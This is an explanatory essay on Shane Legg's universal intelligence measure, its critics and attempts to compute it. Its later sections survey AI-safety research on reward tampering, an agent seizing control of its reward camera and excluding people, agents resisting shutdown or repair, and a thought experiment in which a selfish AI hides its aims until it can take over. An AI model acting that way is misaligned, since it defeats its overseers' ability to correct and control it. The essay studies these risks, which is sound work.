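By the time he wrote the thesis, Legg had presented the measure at several conferences. The most common objection was that it was obviously wrong, and the next most common was that it was obviously right and everybody already knew it. None of the critics who called it wrong would tell him why, including one he followed out of the conference centre and down the street.

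Several objections concern what goes on inside the agent. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in a huge table, and John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Legg replied that he was defining a capacity to succeed, and that a table able to succeed in a wide range of environments would have it. He also argued that the measure already includes any improvement in performance due to consciousness, emotion or creativity, and that they are otherwise irrelevant to building capable machines. His position is consistent, but it relies on his choice of what "intelligence" means.

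Some critics objected that the universe might not be computable. Legg answered that no known law of physics is uncomputable in the sense he needs, and that computable approximations would still be extremely accurate. Others cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. Legg replied that his definition weights problems very unequally. That answers the objection, but it makes the results depend entirely on the choice of weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the formula.

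Legg conceded more about reward. In his framework the reward comes from the environment, whereas in people the brain interprets events as good or bad. He wrote that if the agent controlled its own reward, the perfect agent could give itself the maximum all the time, much like a person taking a perfect drug. He thought a more accurate model would separate the goal system from both the agent and the environment, but he kept the simpler version.

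In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a measure of intelligence should separate skill from the experience and built-in knowledge behind it. Υ counts only the reward an agent earns and ignores how the agent acquired its ability, even though Legg's first chapter distinguishes intelligence from experience. Leike and Hutter's proofs show that an agent could score almost as well as AIXI by memorising what AIXI would do for enough opening turns and acting arbitrarily afterwards. In Legg's defence, reward counts from the first turn, so an agent that learns faster generally scores higher, and a table of memorised actions covering a wide range of environments would be impossibly large. Still, two agents with equal scores may differ greatly in how much their designers had to put in, which matters on Chollet's view.

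### An attempt to compute it

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) estimated it by generating random programs, using each one as an environment, and averaging the rewards that an agent earned. Shorter programs are generated more often, so simpler environments count for more in the average, as they do in Υ. They called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

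Their reference machine was BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for random output. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a turn, since it might never finish. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100, and they ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. They tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs.

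With 100,000 turns per environment, the agents finished in the order that Legg and Veness expected. From lowest to highest, they were:

- an agent that acts at random;
- one that tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations;
- three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation, the best of which adjusts its own learning rate;
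- MC-AIXI, the approximation of AIXI that learned Pac-Man.

MC-AIXI did relatively worse in shorter trials because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Its score rose consistently when it had more time to plan, but using more of its history seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of eight.

The order stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or swapped the positions of reward and observation. These are small changes to one machine, and they acknowledged that they had tried only BF. The experiment shows that a simple machine can rank simple agents sensibly, but it doesn't show whether a quite different machine would produce a similar ranking or how people would score. Legg had suspected that people might not do especially well, since the human brain specialises in certain kinds of information. In a related test by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues,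 people did no better than basic Q-learning, though Legg and Veness thought the test's randomly patterned environments suited algorithms.

### Why a general predictor has to be complex

In chapter 5 of the thesis, Legg asked whether an agent could be as simple and general as AIXI and still be computable. He studied how to predict sequences of bits, because an agent cannot choose its actions well unless it can predict their results. He ignored running time and required only that a predictor eventually stop making mistakes.

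No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any such predictor, a program can run it and output the opposite of each bit it predicts. The predictor gets every bit of that sequence wrong, yet the program is only slightly longer than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, so a predictor that can learn all sequences with complexity up to *n* bits must have a complexity of roughly *n* bits or more. Legg also proved that such predictors exist and need only slightly more than *n* bits.

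He then showed that mathematical proof cannot identify the most powerful predictors. Suppose a program searches through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some predictor can learn every sequence of up to a million bits of complexity, then prints that predictor. The program is short, since it needs only the rules of proof and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits. But the predictor it prints would have a complexity of about a million bits, so no short program could produce it. The search therefore never succeeds, and no such proof exists. Any consistent formal system able to state these claims has a threshold of complexity beyond which such predictors exist but the system cannot prove that any particular one is that powerful. Legg put the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system and machine.

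Legg inferred that research on very general prediction must at some point become mainly experimental. The result has limited practical force, though, because he also proved that the troublesome sequences are "practically impossible to compute". If a program can produce the first *n* bits of a sequence in fewer than 2^*n* steps, one fixed and simple predictor can learn that sequence, but absurdly slowly. The theorems rule out a simple predictor for every sequence up to a given complexity, but a fairly simple one could still handle the sequences that nature and people actually produce. Legg thought that researchers should look for it by focusing on sequences with limits on computing time.

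Legg reviewed attempts to scale the theory down and concluded in 2008 that none came close to realising the power of AIXI. He considered AIXItl, the Gödel machine, and a cut-down AIXI that learned simple two-player games by looking eight turns ahead. He also included his own work with Hutter on a learning rule that sets its own learning rate, which began as an attempt to scale down AIXI but ended up bearing little resemblance to it. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still found a significant gap between the theory and AI practice.

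### How Google DeepMind measures general intelligence now

Legg is now Chief AGI (artificial general intelligence) Scientist at Google DeepMind, where he works on measures that compare machines with people. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which Legg co-authored, rates systems separately on performance and breadth of ability. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg defined minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories.

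In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, again including Legg, proposed a detailed test in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, knowledge of one's own thinking, executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. An AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile shows what percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. Many of the tests do not exist yet, and Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a public competition to design some for five of the faculties.

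This procedure does not use the formula, and it has no universal machine or weighting by complexity. Burnell and colleagues want the tasks kept private so that a system cannot have seen the answers, which partly meets Chollet's demand to separate ability from experience. A profile also avoids weighing one faculty against another, although someone still has to choose the faculties and tasks. The largest change is that humans are now the point of reference. In his thesis, Legg dismissed a human-centred concept of intelligence as too limited to be interesting, whereas the DeepMind Institute, which he helps to direct, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, Legg said in September 2026 that it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived by that standard.

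## What did Legg's thesis say about risk, and what did safety researchers do with the theory?

Legg devoted the last chapter of his thesis to whether somebody might build a machine far more intelligent than people, and what should be done about it now. He wrote that the topic was almost taboo among researchers. He argued that nobody could dismiss the possibility of such a machine, but he did not try to prove that it would be built or say when.

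### The argument of chapter 7

Legg started with the human brain, which he treated as a physical machine with no special ingredient. It weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer in 2008 used 10 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second and fire at most a few hundred times a second. Microchip wires carried signals 4 million times faster and at 20 million times the frequency. Legg admitted that the comparison was debatable, but he found it hard to believe that evolution had reached the limit of possible intelligence. Machines already flew higher and moved faster than any animal, and he saw no reason for intelligence to be different.

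He then discussed several ways to build such a machine. Scaling AIXI down would take a breakthrough that nobody could predict. Simulating a brain would require accurately copying its basic units and their connections, but not understanding all of it. The neocortex, which handles perception, language and planning, has much the same layered structure throughout, so a single learning mechanism might account for most of it. Its computing power was estimated at roughly 10^16 operations a second, ten times what the fastest computer could then do. If that estimate was 100 times too low, Legg expected a ten-year wait for a fast enough computer. He also considered artificial evolution, using the universal intelligence measure to select which programs survive. He declined to say how likely any of these approaches was to work. His list of a dozen techniques that might work included artificial neural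 networks, which later advanced dramatically.

Legg argued that superintelligent machines would have immense consequences because people dominate the planet through intelligence rather than strength or speed. He quoted the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 predicted an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. Legg concluded that even a small chance of this in the foreseeable future made it prudent to prepare. He said preparation had to start early because societies settle ethical questions slowly. Debates over racial and gender equality, for example, had lasted for centuries.

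A tiny chance of a huge effect can seem to justify almost any precaution, so the argument holds only if the chance is more than negligible. The comparison with brains and the list of routes make that plausible, and they are enough to support the argument's modest conclusion.

Legg said little about what might go wrong. Lord Acton had written that power tends to corrupt, but Legg preferred to say that "power amplifies intention". On that view, the danger lies in the intentions of whoever or whatever holds the power. Legg named no other mechanism of harm, although he and Hutter had both noticed that the theory allowed for reward tampering, which can happen without anyone meaning harm.

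Legg called the Singularity Institute "perhaps the premier organisation" for the safe development of powerful AI. Its main researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had written at length about safety, but not yet in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. Legg also mentioned Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with the institute, who was examining whether AIXI could help researchers study the safety of intelligent machines.

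In a 2007 post on the institute's blog, Hay had described a stamp-collecting machine connected to the internet. It predicts how many stamps would result from every sequence of data it could send, then sends the one that would yield the most. Some sequences place bids at online auctions. Others take over people's computers and yield far more stamps, so the machine would choose those over the bids. It is much like AIXI, except that it counts stamps instead of reward and already knows how the world works.

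### What the three men expected

In 2011 the blogger Alexander Kruel emailed AI researchers questions about risk, and Legg's answers were far more specific than his thesis. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He thought prolonged suffering unlikely, because a machine that decided to get rid of people would probably do it efficiently. He wanted much more money spent on the problem but considered culture the bigger obstacle. He also worried that companies and governments might panic and start an arms race once they took the danger seriously.

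Schmidhuber answered the same questions in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. He rated the chance of badly made AI wiping people out as "Low for the next few months". He thought it likely that within a few decades a machine would improve itself to far beyond human level in hours or days, mostly because some of his own group's work seemed close to achieving this. Attempts to ensure that all AIs would be friendly seemed doomed to him. He expected that once somebody published a practical self-improving machine that accepts any utility function, users would give it many different goals, and competition for physical resources would determine which goals survived.

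This argument is about controlling everyone who might build such a machine, and it assumes that somebody will publish the recipe. It doesn't show that a particular machine can't be made safe. Schmidhuber later sounded more reassuring about the outcome, as the title of The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) suggests.

Hutter treated the matter mostly as a technical question. He described the manipulation of human teachers as a problem that any successful AI would cause, not just AIXI. He thought AIXI would probably not hack its own reward because of the long-term damage, which is also why most people avoid hard drugs. The comparison fails if the agent can tamper with its reward and still protect itself. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, he suggested using the theory to work out whether a superintelligence would be benevolent (The New Atlantis, 2009).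 The abstract of a later talk, listed in *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, describes AIXI and its variants as ideally suited to studying such safety questions rigorously.

Legg also told Kruel that he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. At the end of 2011 he added that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic learned vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that plays games, captions images and controls a robot arm, roughly fitted that description in 2022, about two years late. In a later interview reported by The Decoder, Legg again gave a 50% chance by 2028, this time for "minimal AGI", which is not quite the same target.

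### AIXItl against its own copy

Safety researchers were arguing about the theory well before the thesis. *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a selection on Hutter's website, includes an early comment that the work was more exciting in theory than in practice. In 2003, on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence, Yudkowsky announced a fair and physically possible challenge that people could solve but AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant, could not. Legg guessed that it involved Gödel's unprovable statements. Yudkowsky replied that AIXItl would beat people at those, because it could learn from its rewards which statements to call true.

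He had in mind a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. AIXItl treats its opponent as part of the environment. If it assigns a fixed probability *p* to the opponent cooperating, it expects 3*p* from cooperating and 1 + 4*p* from defecting, so it defects whatever *p* is. Its copy makes the same calculation, and they earn 1 each. Two people who know they think alike could reason that their choices will match, so they will earn either 3 each or 1 each, and therefore cooperate.

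Yudkowsky's principle was that an agent should choose as if deciding for every process that reasons the same way. Wei Dai, a computer engineer on the list, objected that game theorists did not generally accept this. Yudkowsky knew that, and *Status of Superrationality* records his disagreement with them. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, did not believe there was any class of problems that people could easily solve and AIXI could not. A later critic complained that anyone can make a decision theory look good or bad by picking suitable games.

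If the game were repeated, AIXI could learn that its opponent's move always matches its own, but only if it sometimes cooperated. Two copies that always defected would never see this evidence. Whichever theory of rational choice is right, the example shows an assumption behind Hutter's guarantee for AIXItl. The guarantee does not cover a world that contains a copy of AIXItl, because the copy needs about 2^*l* times as much computation as any policy that AIXItl considers.

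Another of Yudkowsky's arguments in the same exchange was closer to later work on safety. Goertzel expected to learn how to make an AI moral partly by raising one. Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who builds a completely selfish AI, teaches it that cooperation pays, and punishes it when it misbehaves. The AI behaves well, as the programmer predicted, so all the early evidence looks reassuring. Once the AI is intelligent enough to see that it no longer needs the programmer, it hides this and takes over. Yudkowsky recommended AIXI as a test of such plans because its definition is complete, so nobody can rescue a plan by appealing to features they will add later. Goertzel agreed that the failure could happen but saw no basis for estimating how likely it was.

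### Agents that can change their own reward

AIXI maximises a reward signal, which Hutter assumed people would usually control. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (in Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, eds., 2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied what happens when the agent can control the signal instead. They gave AIXI-like agents a "delusion box", a program that an agent can write to alter its observations and rewards before it receives them.

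A reward-maximising agent programs the box to show the highest reward on every turn. An agent with a goal defined by its observations fakes those observations, and an agent that seeks correct predictions makes its inputs trivially predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone, because it learns nothing about the world from invented observations.

Ring and Orseau then made the agent's code part of the environment, so that the world could damage or rewrite it. A reward maximiser with a delusion box already gets the maximum reward on every turn, so all it has left to do is keep its code intact. They concluded that under reasonable conditions it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. This weakens Hutter's comparison with drugs, because the deluded agent still plans for the long term. It would have a reason to resist being switched off or repaired.

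Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, described more generally how reinforcement learning encourages an agent to gain arbitrary power in order to intervene in its own reward. Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne set out a fuller argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number showing how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that reward depends on the number on the box and the hypothesis that it depends on the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a high number in front of the camera. The test favours the camera hypothesis, which gives the agent a reason to control the camera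 and keep people away from it.

The argument relies on six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

- It forms hypotheses about its world at least as well as people do.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of experiments.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis that its designers intended.
- The experiment that separates the two hypotheses costs little.
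- If no theoretical argument rules out a feat, an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve it.
- It can beat less capable opponents in a contest that it is possible to win.

From these assumptions, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne concluded that the agent would probably take control of its reward, with catastrophic results. It could always use more energy to make its control slightly more secure, which would leave less energy for people.

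Alex Turner, a safety researcher, had disputed the view behind the second assumption a few weeks earlier in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. He argued that reward in training strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the resulting network need not represent or pursue reward. The third assumption is also questionable because designers choose the training data and may be able to favour the intended hypothesis. Both objections concern how closely trained systems resemble AIXI. They don't apply to AIXI itself, which maximises reward by definition.

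### An agent outside its world

AIXI has a different problem with survival. Its formula represents possible worlds as programs that receive actions and return observations, and none of these programs includes the agent's own computation. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, and Emmy, whose body and mind are made of the same material as the rest of her world. AIXI is a good model of Alexei, but any real machine is in Emmy's position.

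Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, called AIXI "Cartesian" in *The Problem with AIXI*, after Descartes, who separated mind from matter. A physical version of AIXItl might drop an anvil on its own computer because it does not recognize that its computation happens there. It could not learn this by trial and error, because the first serious error would destroy it. It also cannot account for the side effects of its computing. For instance, an opponent that can measure the computer's waste heat may refuse to deal with an agent that spends time looking for ways to exploit the opponent.

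Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter gave a partial reply in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Some programs in AIXI's sum stop producing output, so the probabilities AIXI gives to all possible next observations can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.97, the missing 0.03 can serve as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die on this turn, after which its rewards count as zero.

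Because death is worth 0, subtracting a constant from every reward can turn an agent that always protects itself into a suicidal one. Suppose an agent has 10 turns left and can either live safely, earning 0.5 a turn, or do something fatal. Living is worth 5 and death is worth 0, so it lives. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth −5 while death is still worth 0, so the agent kills itself. If the number of turns were fixed, the subtraction would change nothing. Martin and colleagues also proved that the agent grows more confident in its own survival over time, because each turn it survives rules out programs that would have ended earlier.

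The result shows that AIXI can represent its own death as an end to its observations. It still has no model of itself as an object, so it cannot foresee that damage might leave it running but changed. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring examined one such case, in which the environment can alter the agent's memory, and showed that in some such environments only random behaviour can be optimal.

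An obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions as well as its observations. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, defined Self-AIXI, which predicts its own actions instead of searching through every future plan, and proved that its behaviour converges to AIXI's. But in 2025 Cole Wyeth and Hutter studied a variant that predicts actions and observations together, and proved that it has failures of the kind critics had described.

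*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports more success in games between agents. An agent that is uncertain about its own future actions can treat them as evidence about opponents that run a similar algorithm. This allows forms of cooperation that standard agents cannot reach, which is close to what Yudkowsky asked for in 2003. Wyeth and Hutter also extended AIXI in 2025 to goals other than total reward. They pointed out that the missing probability could represent either death or complete ignorance of what comes next, and that these readings lead to different ways of valuing the future.

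### Designs meant to be safer

Changing the goal is one response to reward tampering. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value*, from the same 2011 proceedings, replaces the reward with uncertainty about what people want. For each action *a*, his agent calculates:

$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here *h* is a possible complete history and *U* is a candidate utility function. The agent values each history by averaging over the candidates, weighted by how likely each is to be the right one given that history. A high reward is then at most evidence about the goal. Whether this works depends on *P*(*U*|*h*), the rule for interpreting evidence about values, which Dewey left to the designers. In a newsgroup discussion of the paper (Welch and Tyler 2011), Curt Welch said he could think of many ways to reduce the problem but could not think of any intelligence entirely free of it.

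In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter described an agent that learns values by treating reward as evidence about the true utility function. They proved that the agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward if it is allowed only actions that it does not expect to shift its beliefs about that function in a particular direction. Bill Hibbard, whom Yudkowsky had criticised in 2003 for relying on reinforcement, also came to work on the problem. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he used equations to describe unintended AI behaviours and to propose designs that avoid them. One of his proposals defines the goal in terms of the agent's learned model of the world, so the agent gains nothing by fooling its own sensors.

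Another approach shortens the agent's horizon. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, describes an agent that is sealed in a room with a human operator and maximizes only the reward in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so nothing the agent causes outside can increase that reward. They proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as a human mentor and stops seeking influence over the outside world. The proof that it stops seeking influence relies on an assumption about how much memory different models of the world require, and the agent's early period lacks the same protection.

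Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, also from 2020, considers a set of plausible world models and judges each policy by the worst of them. When even its best policy looks poor, it can hand the decision to a mentor. Cohen and Hutter proved that, with a probability as close to 1 as the designers like, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will never cause a given kind of event for the first time. The designers don't have to list the events they fear. The agent's performance comes to match or exceed the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often. Like AIXI, it cannot run on any real computer.

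### Where the people went

In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought the company in 2014. Peter Thiel, whom Legg's thesis lists among the speakers at the Singularity Institute's 2007 conference, was an early investor. Hutter moved to the Australian National University in 2006 and later joined DeepMind, where he was a senior research scientist when he appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast. His former student Everitt also joined DeepMind and continued to study the incentives of AI agents.

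As a student, Jan Leike proved with Hutter how badly AIXI can behave under the wrong universal machine. He later turned to methods for training AI systems from human feedback. After working at DeepMind he moved to OpenAI, where from 2023 he led a large alignment project with Ilya Sutskever. He resigned in May 2024, saying that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic to continue his alignment work.
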